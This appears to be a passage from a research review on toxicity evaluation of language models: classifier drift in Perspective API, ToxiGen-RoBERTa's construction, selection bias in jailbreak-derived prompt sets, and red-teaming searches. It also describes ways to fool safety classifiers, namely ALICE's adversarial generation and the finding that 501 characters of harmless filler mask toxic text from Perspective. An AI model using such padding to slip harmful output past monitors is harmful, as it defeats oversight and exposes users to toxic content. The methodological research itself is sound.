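Llama 2-Chat 7B had the highest average of these three models on the ToxiGen prompts but the lowest on the harder prompts. It was also less toxic than ChatGPT in Meta's own ToxiGen test, though that test used a different scorer and different prompts. The low averages on ToxiGen prompts are a poor guide to which model produces more plainly toxic text.

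Llama 2-Chat 7B's scores for identity attacks, meaning hateful comments about someone's identity, suggest the same thing. They averaged 8.7 on the ToxiGen prompts and 8.0 on the harder prompts, although the model's other five scores were all higher on the harder prompts. Luong and colleagues explain that ToxiGen prompts lead models to make statements about minority groups, which raises the likelihood of identity attacks. The higher score could reflect more hateful statements or just more statements about these groups, and an average can't distinguish between the two.

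Researchers can guard against this by reporting both kinds of result. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), which compares reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones, reports both the average Perspective score and the probability of scoring 0.5 or more. If two model sizes differ only in the average, researchers should read a sample of the low-scoring outputs before calling one size less toxic.

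### Choosing harder prompts

Harder prompts raise toxicity rates enough for ordinary sample sizes to reveal differences. Luong and colleagues used their own collection of harder prompts, the Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity dataset (TET). It contains 2,546 prompts from a public archive of over a million real conversations with 25 language models. Some are ordinary requests, and others are jailbreaks, prompts that people write to get around a model's safety training.

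To build the dataset, Luong and colleagues first used HateBERT, a classifier trained on text from controversial Reddit communities, to find 6,571 prompts that had drawn toxic responses in the original conversations. They then gave those prompts to five open models and scored the new responses with Perspective. For each of the six attributes, they ranked the prompts by score for each model, averaged the ranks across models and kept the top 1,000. Many prompts appeared in more than one list, so the total is well below 6,000.

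The results cover three sizes of Llama 2-Chat and two of Orca 2, Microsoft's instruction-tuned models. Lower scores are better.

| Average score | Llama 2-Chat 7B | Llama 2-Chat 13B | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Orca 2 7B | Orca 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 23.0 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 41.8 | 43.3 |
| Severe toxicity | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 20.5 | 23.3 |
| Identity attack | 8.0 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 27.8 | 21.7 |
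| Insult | 12.6 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 27.5 | 28.1 |
| Profanity | 15.8 | 11.9 | 10.7 | 38.2 | 42.0 |
| Threat | 5.7 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 16.6 | 15.7 |

All six Llama 2-Chat scores fall as the model gets larger, a trend that the near-zero ToxiGen rates could not have shown. For Orca 2, however, the larger model scores worse on four attributes and better on two.

However, the selection process may have produced some of the Llama 2-Chat trend. Llama 2-Chat 7B was one of the five models whose scores determined which prompts entered the dataset, but the 13B and 70B versions were not, so the dataset over-represents prompts on which the 7B model did badly. As an extreme example, suppose two models each give toxic answers to 100 of 10,000 prompts, but to different ones. If a researcher keeps only the 100 prompts on which the first model failed, its toxicity rate becomes 100% and the other model's becomes zero,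 although the two were equally toxic on the full set.

The bias in TET is much weaker, because Luong and colleagues averaged the ranks of five models. Still, the toxicity scores follow the pattern that selection would produce, falling by 4.7 points between 7B and 13B but by only 0.4 between 13B and 70B. Orca 2 7B also helped to select the prompts, yet it scores slightly better for toxicity than the 13B version, so selection doesn't always create an apparent benefit from size. The comparison between 13B and 70B is the fairest in the table, and it shows very little difference. The table doesn't show how far training reduced toxicity, because it doesn't include the Llama 2 base models.

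Researchers can reduce selection bias by choosing prompts without looking at the responses of the models they plan to compare. At Scale Labs, a safety team member who hadn't written any of the prompts or seen any model's responses made the selection. The prompts could still be biased, because their writers had practised mainly on three models, including Llama 2-Chat 13B.

The mix of prompts in a dataset can also change which model looks more toxic. Luong and colleagues grouped some of their jailbreaks by template. On one template, ChatGPT's average toxicity score was 58.3 and Orca 2 7B's was 25.8, while on another the scores were 3.2 and 44.5. The mix could also affect a comparison between two sizes of one model if they have different weaknesses.

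*How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) replaces the fixed dataset with an automated search called EvoTox. One language model, guided by a toxicity classifier, repeatedly revises prompts to draw more toxic responses from another. Because the search adapts to each model, it can keep finding difficult prompts after a fixed set has become too easy. People also rated the fluency of the prompts and the toxicity of the responses, which helps check that the search hasn't merely found strange text that confuses the classifier.

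A search shows how toxic a model can become when researchers try to provoke it, but it doesn't measure how often the model is toxic. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) draws this general distinction between finding a failure and estimating its probability. To compare model sizes fairly, researchers would need to allow each size the same number of search attempts and repeat the search several times, since one lucky find could otherwise determine the result.

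### Asking people to judge the answers

Meta's human evaluation of Llama 2-Chat used roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts, made up of 1,351 single prompts and 623 longer conversations. They covered criminal activities, hateful or harmful behaviour, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine and finance.

Three people rated each answer on a five-point scale. A score of 5 meant a safe and very helpful answer, 4 a safe answer with minor problems unrelated to safety, and 3 a safe answer that was unhelpful or had other serious faults. A score of 2 meant a mild or moderate safety violation, and 1 meant a severe one. Meta counted an answer as a violation if most raters gave it a 1 or 2. The raters agreed closely, averaging 0.92 for Llama 2-Chat on an agreement statistic with a maximum of 1.

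Meta charted the violation rates by model size and described them as low across all sizes. *Llama We Doing This Again?*, a commentary on the release, puts them at about 4%, compared with 7% for ChatGPT. Meta's text gives one pair of numbers, 3.88 and 4.45, in a sentence about Falcon and the 34B chat model. The wording suggests violation percentages, but the same sentence also discusses the five-point rating scale. Because the numbers could be average ratings instead, they can't safely be used to rank the two models.

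A violation rate of about 4% is high enough to compare models usefully. With 1,974 prompts, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two such models is about 1.2 percentage points. A test of this size would usually detect a fall from 4% to 2%, but not one from 4% to 3.5%. Low rates at all four sizes therefore rule out very large differences, but not smaller ones.

Llama 2-Chat had relatively more violations in the unqualified advice category, partly because it sometimes left out a disclaimer. The comparison with other developers' models may favour Llama 2-Chat, because Meta wrote the test prompts around the same risk categories it had used in safety training. Meta warned that the choice of prompts, its content standards and the raters' subjective judgements could affect the results.

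Falcon usually answered in one or two sentences, which gave it less opportunity to write anything unsafe but also made its answers less helpful. Its violation rate looked similar to that of the 34B chat model, but its average rating was much lower because many of its answers received a 3. Falcon also did particularly well on single prompts and much worse in longer conversations. Answer length can affect a comparison of model sizes in the same way, so researchers should report it alongside the violation rate.

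## How have changes to Perspective altered published comparisons?

Perspective can give the same text different scores in different years, because Jigsaw, which runs the service, sometimes replaces the model behind it. Researchers call this classifier drift. When one team rescored the same texts with a later version, the number of prompts classed as toxic in RealToxicityPrompts fell by almost half, and 24 of the 37 models on the HELM benchmark changed rank. Comparisons of model sizes are most at risk when they combine scores from different dates.

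### Why does a hosted scorer change?

Researchers who use Perspective send text to Jigsaw's servers and get a score from whichever model is running there at the time. With a downloaded classifier, they can keep using the same file for years.

Jigsaw has had good reasons to update that model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) compares the first version of Perspective's toxicity model with the fifth. The first performed poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Jigsaw's team worked on the problem, and the fifth version treated identity terms more evenly. Slurs and coded language also change over time, which Hartmann and colleagues accept as a sound reason for retraining.

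*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger change, replacing separate models for different languages with a single model called a Charformer. It reads text as a sequence of bytes, roughly one per letter in English, and learns how to group them, whereas most language classifiers split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. This makes it better at recognising misspelled and disguised swearwords. Jigsaw launched it on 9 December 2021 for ten additional languages. The launch didn't affect English or the other existing languages, but Jigsaw planned to move them later.

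Jigsaw's tests showed little difference between the old and new models in English. Lees and colleagues measured the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, which was 97.4% for the existing model and 97.7% for the larger version of the new one. However, this measure depends only on the order of the scores. If a new model halved every score, the measure would stay the same, but no text would score above 0.5, so every toxicity rate based on that threshold would fall to zero. A developer could therefore reasonably treat two versions as equivalent even though they produce very different toxicity rates.

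Perspective's users can't choose to keep an older version. Jigsaw announces some updates in an online group, but Pozzobon and colleagues found a warning there that it can't announce every update and that scores may change without notice. Users have to detect many changes themselves. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, noticed one in May 2022, when many of the Reddit, Twitter and YouTube comments they were scoring began to receive much lower scores. They don't identify the cause. The new architecture is an obvious candidate, because Lees and colleagues had described the plan to extend it only three months earlier, but the timing alone doesn't prove the connection.

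### Rescoring RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman and colleagues scored their dataset before September 2020. Pozzobon and colleagues scored it again in February 2023.

| | Published scores | Rescored in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average prompt score | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Average score of the sentences' second halves | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

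About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed in the other direction, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 46%. Pozzobon and colleagues reported a 49% fall, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure, but it doesn't match the counts. The share of full sentences scoring 0.5 or more fell from half originally to a quarter by 2023.

Some of the largest changes look like corrections. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, probably because the first word of the club's name had raised the old score. The score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Most of the largest increases were for prompts with compound or misspelled swearwords, such as one containing "bullshitters", which rose from 0.10 to 0.78. A model that processes individual characters should handle such words better.

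These examples are the most extreme changes in each direction, so they don't show whether the other changes were improvements. Words such as "black", "white" and "sex" were common in the prompts that went from toxic to non-toxic. The old model may have scored prompts with those words too high, or the new one may miss some hostile uses of them. Only human labels could show how often each happened.

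Perspective's scores changed by different amounts for different attributes. Pozzobon and colleagues measured how far the scores would have to move, on average, to turn the old distribution into the new one. The distance was 0.189 for threats, 0.097 for toxicity and 0.046 for flirtation. A researcher therefore can't estimate the drift in one attribute and apply the same correction to the others.

### Rescoring HELM

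HELM's maintainers add models over time and keep each model's original scores. In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models then on the benchmark. On toxic prompts, 24 models changed rank on toxicity rate and 21 on expected maximum toxicity. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved the most, from 35th least toxic to 23rd, as its toxicity rate fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

Most models' toxicity rates barely changed, though. The paper reports 13 changed rates in its text, but its full results table shows 15, which leaves 22 models with the same rate to a tenth of a percentage point. The average change was also small. The text gives it as 0.018, or 1.8 points, but the table implies only about 0.18 points. Ranks changed so much because many models had similar rates, with 19 of the 37 starting between 8.5% and 10.7%. A model whose own rate stayed the same could also change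 rank when others moved past it.

Expected maximum toxicity fell by between 0.024 and 0.036 for four OpenAI models and changed by no more than 0.008 for any other model. This is probably because HELM's maintainers had scored those four earlier than most of the others. Pozzobon and colleagues found no change for recently added models, as one would expect if the same version of Perspective had scored them both times. HELM launched in November 2022, six months after the drop that Wu and Resnick noticed, so its maintainers may have scored most models after the largest change.

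HELM's results aren't comparable with those of studies that follow Gehman and colleagues' original method, because its procedure is different. Besides using five outputs per prompt, HELM takes Perspective's score for the first section that the service identifies in an output, not the score for the whole output. It also counts identical toxic outputs only once but still divides by five, so a model that gives the same toxic answer five times has a toxicity rate of 20% on that prompt, not 100%.

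Some models may have often produced identical outputs. HELM's default settings can restrict a model to its most probable next token, depending on how the developer's service interprets them, so the model repeats the same answer. Cohere's eight models, which were among the least toxic, fit this pattern. Their toxicity rates ranged from 1.4% to 2.2%, and their toxicity probabilities were almost exactly five times as high. If each model gave the same answer five times, counting every copy would raise its toxicity rate to between 7% and 11%, close to the rates of many other models. This inference from the published percentages suggests that the counting rule may have affected the ranking far more than drift did.

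The same rule could distort a comparison between base and preference-trained models. If training makes a model's answers more repetitive, HELM's method will show a fall in toxicity even when the model is just as likely to give a toxic answer.

### An example with OpenAI's models

HELM's results include four OpenAI base models, ada, babbage, curie and davinci, and versions trained to follow instructions. The base models are generally assumed to increase in size in that order. The table gives toxicity rates on toxic prompts, taken from the EMNLP conference version of the study, and reductions calculated from those rates.

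| | Ada | Babbage | Curie | Davinci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, original | 8.8% | 8.6% | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Trained model, original | 6.5% | 10.4% | 10.7% | 10.1% |
| Reduction in points, original | 2.3 | −1.8 | −1.7 | 0.4 |
| Base model, rescored | 8.5% | 8.3% | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| Trained model, rescored | 5.4% | 9.5% | 9.0% | 10.1% |
| Reduction in points, rescored | 3.1 | −1.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

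The trained models are text-ada-001, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001 and text-davinci-002. In the original results, text-davinci-002 was the third most toxic of the four. After rescoring, it was the most toxic, although its own rate hadn't changed.

Rescoring also changed the reductions. Originally, training appeared to make davinci slightly less toxic and curie more toxic, a difference of 2.1 points in favour of the larger model. After rescoring, there was no difference between the two. Davinci's apparent reduction disappeared because the base model's rate fell by half a point while the trained model's rate stayed the same. The original comparison had probably compared an older score for the base model with a newer one for the trained model.

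These figures show drift, but they are poor evidence about the effect of size. OpenAI didn't disclose the models' sizes, and text-davinci-002 was released later than the other three trained models and may have had different training and a different base model.

The samples were also small. Judging by the percentages, HELM used 223 toxic prompts, or 1,115 outputs per model, so text-curie-001's fall of 1.7 points represents about 19 outputs. Even if all outputs are independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two models with rates near 10% is about 2.5 points. The gaps between the three larger trained models are smaller than that, so neither the old nor the new ranking shows which of them is the most toxic. But sampling error can't explain why the ranking changed, because Perspective scored the same outputs both times.

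### Why do old prompt labels cause trouble?

Many studies that use RealToxicityPrompts separate toxic from non-toxic prompts using the prompt scores published in 2020, but score new outputs with the current version of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues consider this incorrect because the two sets of scores come from conflicting versions.

Rescoring only the outputs of five models from the original RealToxicityPrompts study lowered measured toxicity for both toxic and non-toxic prompts. Rescoring the prompts as well, and regrouping them by their new scores, raised it again, especially for toxic prompts. The HELM results for text-curie-001 show the same pattern.

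| Toxicity rate of text-curie-001 | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt labels, old output scores | 10.7% | 2.2% |
| Old prompt labels, new output scores | 9.0% | 1.7% |
| New prompt labels, new output scores | 12.8% | 2.1% |

Between the second and third rows, both rates rise even though the outputs and their scores are the same. The percentages imply that the new labels cut the toxic group from 223 prompts to about 116. The prompts that moved to the non-toxic group had produced toxic outputs about 5% of the time, less often than the prompts that stayed in the toxic group but more often than those already in the non-toxic group, so moving them raised both averages. About 3.3% of all outputs were toxic under either set of labels.

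Old labels do less harm within a single study. If every model size receives the same prompts, the comparison is fair because the labels define a fixed group, even though about half of the "toxic" prompts no longer count as toxic. The problem is larger when researchers compare one model's result from a study with old labels to another's from a study with new ones. Between two such studies, the same model, text-curie-001, would look 42% more toxic in one than in the other.

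The choice of labels can also change the order of models within a study. With new labels, text-babbage-001 has the highest toxicity rate of the four trained OpenAI models, at 14.6%, followed by text-davinci-002 at 14.1%. For the same outputs, text-curie-001 is the most toxic in the original results, text-davinci-002 when only the outputs are rescored, and text-babbage-001 when the prompts are rescored as well.

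### Uniform drift and drift that depends on wording

Drift is uniform when all texts with the same old score receive the same new score. If every score falls by 0.1, for example, each model's average also falls by 0.1, apart from a small deviation because scores near zero can't fall that far. This kind of uniform drift changes the level of measured toxicity but not the differences between model sizes or their ranking.

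Toxicity rates are less stable than average scores because they depend on how many scores lie just above the threshold. Suppose a small model produces 100 toxic outputs in 1,000, and 60 of them score between 0.5 and 0.6. A large model produces 80 toxic outputs in 1,000, and only 10 of them score in that range. If every score falls by 0.1, the small model has 40 toxic outputs left and the large model has 70, which reverses their ranking. Researchers can check for this by calculating the rates at several thresholds. If the ranking holds at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, a modest uniform shift is unlikely to reverse it.

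That check doesn't help when drift depends on wording, because two texts with the same old score can receive very different new scores. The sentence about the football club lost almost its entire score, while a plain insult that also scored 0.87 might have lost very little. If small and large models tend to use different words, their toxicity rates will change by different amounts, and their ranking may change too. The same can happen when comparing a base model, which may swear more, with a trained one, which may talk more about prejudice.

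Research on detoxification methods provides some evidence of uneven drift. UDDIA, published in 2022, adjusts a model's word probabilities during generation to make the output less toxic and less biased. Its developers compared it with five baselines whose results came from a 2021 paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs a few months after a conference accepted the UDDIA paper, its expected maximum toxicity had fallen from 33.2% to 23.6%. (The developers may have scored their outputs well before publication, so the drift could have taken longer than those few months.)

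Measured toxicity fell for the baselines too, but not by the same proportion. Pozzobon and colleagues put the six methods on a scale from 0 for the least toxic to 1 for the most toxic. After rescoring, UDDIA moved 0.11 towards the more toxic end, while the DAPT baseline, which trains a model further on non-toxic text, moved 0.15 towards the less toxic end.

UDDIA may have moved because its developers scored its outputs later than the 2021 baselines were scored. If the older version of Perspective gave higher scores, it would have made the baselines look worse by comparison. DAPT's move is better evidence that wording matters, because its original scores came from the same paper as those of the other baselines, two of which hardly moved on the scale.

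### When is it enough to score every model on one day?

Scoring every output with the same version of Perspective solves the problem of mixed dates. Suppose a researcher takes a base model's toxicity rate from an old paper and scores the trained model today. The measured reduction is

B(old) − P(new) = [B(new) − P(new)] + [B(old) − B(new)]

where B and P are the base and trained models' rates, as before, and the words in brackets refer to the version of the scorer. The first part is the reduction according to the new version. The second part is drift, which the researcher would mistake for an effect of training. For the OpenAI davinci models, the apparent reduction of 0.4 points consists of −0.1 points from the first part and 0.5 from the second.

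Scoring everything on one day is enough to compare models within a study, such as whether toxicity fell more at 70B than at 7B according to that version of Perspective. Ouyang and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3 and InstructGPT is valid in this sense if they scored all their models at about the same time. Same-day scoring isn't enough to compare the results with rates in older papers. Another version might also rank the models differently, because drift that depends on wording could affect some models more than others.

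*Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It used Perspective to check results about politicians' language from another measure. The differences between parties held up in comparisons within one period and language. Perspective showed no trend over time, which the paper attributes partly to retraining. But retraining can hide a trend only if researchers score texts from different years on different dates, since a single version would apply the same standard to every year. The flat trend therefore does not measure how much Perspective changed, and Perspective may have detected no increase.

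Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of control texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, the earlier models' outputs need rescoring too. A large scoring job can run for days, and Jigsaw could update Perspective partway through, so a researcher can also score the control texts at the beginning and end of a single study. Both checks will work only until 31 December 2026, when Perspective closes, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

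If rescoring isn't possible, human labels can be used to compare scores from two versions. Wu and Resnick had five people judge each of 3,460 comments from August 2021, and counted a comment as toxic if most of its judges said it was. They then estimated the probability that a comment with a given score was toxic, separately for the old and new versions of Perspective. After the change in May 2022, the same score corresponded to a higher probability of toxicity.

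These estimates largely removed the effect of the update. The uncorrected share of toxic comments dropped sharply as soon as Perspective changed, while the estimated share rose slightly on Reddit and YouTube and fell slightly on Twitter. Wu and Resnick consider it unlikely that toxicity fell on all three sites just then, so the steadier estimates are more believable.

Adapting this method to language models would take a lot of labelling. The relationship between scores and human judgements differed between the three sites even within one version of Perspective, so it may also differ between base and trained models or between small and large ones. Researchers would need to label outputs from each group, including enough toxic ones to estimate the relationship. Toxic outputs are hard to find when a trained model's toxicity rate is close to zero.

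There is much less evidence about drift after 2023. Hartmann and colleagues (2026) leave measuring it across their collection of scored datasets to future work. Anyone comparing a 2023 score with a 2026 score therefore can't assume that Perspective stayed the same, and has no established correction to apply if it changed.

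## Do Perspective and ToxiGen-RoBERTa measure the same thing?

Perspective and ToxiGen-RoBERTa measure different but overlapping things. Jigsaw built Perspective to find rude comments in online discussions, while ToxiGen-RoBERTa detects harmful statements about minority groups, including statements without slurs or swearwords. Even if neither scorer changed, one could show toxicity falling more in a large model than in a small one, while the other showed the reverse.

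The training details in the table come from Lees and colleagues for Perspective and Hartvigsen and colleagues for ToxiGen-RoBERTa.

| | Perspective | ToxiGen-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments likely to make people leave a discussion | Harmful statements, nearly all about minority groups |
| Labelled training texts | 38 million records, based on texts that users sent to Perspective | 8,960 statements that GPT-3 wrote |
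| Typical length | An online comment | A sentence of about 90 characters |
| Output | Scores from 0 to 1 for toxicity and related attributes, such as threats and insults | A probability that the text is toxic |
| Threshold | Usually 0.5, sometimes 0.7 or higher | Taking the more probable label amounts to 0.5 |

### What does a Perspective score mean?

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the people who labelled the training data could call a comment toxic if it met either condition. They also doubt that toxic comments make people leave, citing an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there. A chatbot's answer isn't usually part of a group discussion, so rudeness is the part of the definition that applies most naturally.

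When Gehman and colleagues read the score as a probability, they relied on Jigsaw's calibration, which should mean that about 70% of texts scoring 0.7 are toxic. Calibration holds only for a similar mix of texts. If half of Jigsaw's texts were toxic, as Hartmann and colleagues say, Bayes' rule converts a score *s* into the odds that a text is toxic in a collection where the toxic share is π:

odds = [s / (1 − s)] × [π / (1 − π)]

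When half the texts are toxic, a text that scores 0.5 has a 50% chance of being toxic. When 5% are toxic, that chance falls to 5%, and a text that scores 0.9 has about a 32% chance. The conversion assumes that the texts otherwise resemble Jigsaw's, which is doubtful for language model outputs. Still, it shows why the same score is weaker evidence of toxicity for text from a preference-trained model that is rarely toxic than for text from its base model.

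A higher score doesn't mean a more serious offence either. A text full of swearwords may score higher than a calmly worded threat.

### How Hartvigsen and colleagues built ToxiGen

Earlier classifiers often flagged harmless sentences that mentioned a minority group and missed prejudice expressed without slurs. Hartvigsen and colleagues blamed this partly on the training data. In one dataset of social media posts, over 93% of mentions of Jewish people were toxic, so a classifier could learn to treat any mention of them as a sign of toxicity. Hartvigsen and colleagues set out to create roughly equal numbers of toxic and benign statements about each of 13 groups.

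For each group, the team collected 20 to 50 benign and 20 to 50 toxic example sentences. The benign examples came from blogs and news articles, and the toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. The team also used GPT-3 to write more examples and kept the best. To produce a new statement, they gave GPT-3 a list of five examples, all toxic or all benign, and had it write the next item. They gave the new statement the same label as the list.

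This method produced 260,012 statements. The other 14,174 came from ALICE, a method that steers GPT-3 towards sentences that a classifier will get wrong. ALICE builds a sentence one token at a time and ranks each possible next token by

0.5 × log p(token | text so far) + 0.5 × log p(chosen label | text including the token)

ALICE combines word probabilities from GPT-3 with label probabilities from the classifier HateBERT. When the prompt lists toxic examples, ALICE favours wording that continues the hateful theme but that HateBERT scores as benign. When the prompt lists benign examples, it favours wording that HateBERT scores as toxic. HateBERT missed 59% of the toxic statements made with ALICE, compared with 27% of those made without it.

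Labelling statements by the list they continued was unreliable for the toxic half. The team had people check 8,960 statements. Among those that continued toxic lists, people judged only 58% of the ordinary statements and 67% of the ALICE statements to be toxic. For benign lists, the labels were right at least 90% of the time. ToxiGen-RoBERTa avoids much of this problem because the team made it by fine-tuning ToxDectRoBERTa, an existing toxicity classifier, on the human labels for the 8,960 statements.

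The human labels have limits too. Raters scored each statement from 1 to 5 for how harmful it would seem, once as if a person had written it and once as if an AI system had. The team took the higher rating and counted anything above 3 as toxic. In a separate test set of 792 statements, all three raters chose the same category (toxic, ambiguous or non-toxic) 55% of the time, and at least two agreed 93% of the time. Raters could also miss coded references. They labelled a message praising MGTOW, a misogynistic movement, as non-toxic, probably because they didn't recognise the name.

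### Accuracy on human-written text

Hartvigsen and colleagues also fine-tuned HateBERT and ToxDectRoBERTa on ToxiGen's automatic labels and tested both models on three sets of human-written text. Each score is the chance that the model ranks a toxic text above a non-toxic one, as in Jigsaw's tests of Perspective, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

| Test set | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | ToxDectRoBERTa before | ToxDectRoBERTa after |
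|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ToxiGen, human-labelled | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Fine-tuning helped on every dataset, but far more on ToxiGen's own statements than on human-written text. The paper highlights gains of 7 to 19 points on human-written text, which match HateBERT's results. ToxDectRoBERTa, which is more similar to ToxiGen-RoBERTa, gained only 5 to 9 points.

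These figures don't directly measure ToxiGen-RoBERTa, because it was trained on the human labels instead. *ROBBIE* (2023), a study of bias in language models, gives the ToxiGen classifier's score as 93%, which appears to be the 0.93 in the table. It also quotes 97.7% for Perspective. We can't tell from these two scores which classifier is better, because each was tested on text similar to its training data.

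### Three sentences that could divide the scorers

The following sentences are invented. The likely results are predictions from the scorers' definitions and known weaknesses, not measured scores.

"This damn printer has jammed again" contains a mild swearword but insults nobody. Perspective might give it a fairly high score because swearwords are common in rude comments. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the developers of Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's public data, warn that it treats profanity as toxic whatever the tone. ToxiGen-RoBERTa is probably less likely to flag the sentence because it isn't about a group. However, Hartvigsen and colleagues didn't test untargeted swearing, and fewer than 2% of ToxiGen statements contain swearwords or slurs.

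"Women make lovely colleagues, but they aren't suited to difficult decisions" is a polite stereotype of the kind ToxiGen-RoBERTa is supposed to detect. Perspective would probably give it a low score, since Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech.

The sentence "It was cruel to call the gay pupils 'sissies'" quotes a slur to object to it, so neither scorer should flag it. Perspective might flag it anyway, because earlier research found that it labelled replies to hate speech as hateful. ToxiGen-RoBERTa could do better, since ToxiGen includes many benign statements about the same groups as its toxic ones, and one of its published example prompts rejects a stereotype about Native Americans. But the dataset contains so few slurs that the classifier had little opportunity to learn the difference between using one and quoting one.

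Preference training can change how often a model writes each kind of sentence. A model that still writes stereotypes but words them more politely may improve greatly on Perspective but hardly at all on ToxiGen-RoBERTa.

### Why are long chat answers difficult to score?

Online comments and single statements are poor training examples for a classifier that scores chat answers several paragraphs long. A long answer may contain one hateful sentence among twenty harmless ones, or describe a prejudice before explaining why it is wrong. Its meaning can also depend on the prompt. For example, "Yes, that's true of most of them" looks harmless on its own but may agree with a prejudice stated in the question. Researchers usually score the answer alone, so neither scorer can take the prompt into account.

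*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) compared Perspective scores with human ratings of model outputs and found a low correlation for outputs of under 50 words that followed toxic prompts. It also found that the correlation fell significantly among outputs scoring above 0.75 when researchers applied methods to reduce toxicity. Those methods differed from today's preference training, so the size of the effect may differ too. But a scorer could also be less reliable on a preference-trained model's outputs than on the base model's, which would make comparisons between the two less reliable.

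Perspective also appears to ignore most of a long answer. Talas and Hutchings (2023) reported in *Hacker's Paradise* that only the first 501 characters affected the score. While studying song lyrics on a cybercrime forum, they noticed that a post full of swearwords had scored only 0.18. The user had begun the post with a few harmless lines of commentary, and without them the score rose to 0.63.

Talas and Hutchings then put harmless filler in front of 120 posts. Once the filler was 501 characters long, every post got the same score as the filler alone. Putting 501 spaces in front of a post always produced a score of 0.14. Perspective's response never showed the limit, because the service accepted texts of up to 20 kilobytes and returned a score that supposedly covered the whole text. Talas and Hutchings reported the problem to the Perspective team as a bug.

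Hartmann and colleagues repeat this finding without retesting it, but other evidence is consistent with it. Lees and colleagues pretrained their version of Perspective on sequences of at most 512 bytes, or about 512 English characters. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) scored ten documents whole and in chunks of 2,000 and 5,000 characters, and got different results each time. A length limit could explain the differences, but so could other features of the scorer. The claim is well supported for 2023, though Jigsaw may have changed the limit since. Until Perspective closes, researchers can check whether the limit still applies by scoring a toxic sentence with 501 spaces in front of it.

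The limit hardly matters for the classic RealToxicityPrompts test, whose 20-token outputs are about 80 characters long, but it could seriously distort a comparison of chat models. Suppose two models each include one toxic sentence in 10% of their answers, equally likely to appear anywhere. One model's answers are 800 characters long and the other's are 2,000. The first 501 characters are 63% of the shorter answers and 25% of the longer ones, so the measured toxicity rates would be roughly 6.3% and 2.5%, even if Perspective detected every toxic sentence within the limit. If larger models write longer answers, they will look less toxic than they are.

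Researchers can avoid this by scoring an answer in pieces of up to 500 characters and keeping the highest score. Longer answers then have more chances of a false alarm because they have more pieces, so it also helps to compare an equal length of text from each model. ToxiGen-RoBERTa probably has a higher limit, since standard RoBERTa models process up to 512 tokens, or about 2,000 characters. An answer of that length is still more than 20 times as long as the average ToxiGen statement.

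### How often do different scorers agree?

*Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2023) comes closest to a direct comparison. Its figures suggest that Perspective missed about 72% of toxic ToxiGen statements, while a RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on ToxiGen missed 34%. That classifier was not the released ToxiGen-RoBERTa, and it had the advantage of training on similar text.

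*Whispering Experts* (2024), which studies ways to reduce toxicity in language models, compared open classifiers with Perspective using kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The classifier that best matched Perspective had a kappa of 0.66. Another had a kappa of only 0.15, and labelled 17.1% of texts toxic when Perspective labelled 55.7% toxic. It therefore gave the same label as Perspective to about 54% of texts, compared with 46% by chance. Perspective flagged roughly four-fifths of the texts that this classifier flagged, but the classifier flagged only about a quarter of those that Perspective did. Much of the disagreement could therefore come from the choice of threshold. The range between classifiers is too wide to assume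 that ToxiGen-RoBERTa agrees closely with Perspective.

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) found that a RoBERTa toxicity classifier's scores correlated highly with those of other classifiers. But a strong correlation wouldn't be enough to show that Perspective and ToxiGen-RoBERTa measure the same thing, because toxicity rates can still differ if one classifier usually gives higher scores.

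Some disagreements between classifiers come from different definitions rather than mistakes. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) lists the outputs on which Perspective and Meta's Llama Guard differed most. One promoted marijuana seeds in ordinary commercial language and scored 0.93 on Llama Guard and 0.08 on Perspective. Text about drugs may be unsafe under a content policy without being rude. These are extreme examples, so they don't show how often the two classifiers disagree.

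Even scorers with similar aims may give different results for the same model. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* used a RoBERTa classifier trained to detect abuse aimed at group characteristics such as religion or gender. It found that Llama 2 7B's toxicity rate fell from 9.2% to 6.3% after Meta's chat training. On 100 prompts about gender, the rate rose from 7% to 15%, though a difference of eight outputs could easily be due to chance. Meta's own test with ToxiGen-RoBERTa showed a fall from 21.25% to zero. The two tests used different prompts, so the scorer may explain only part of the difference.

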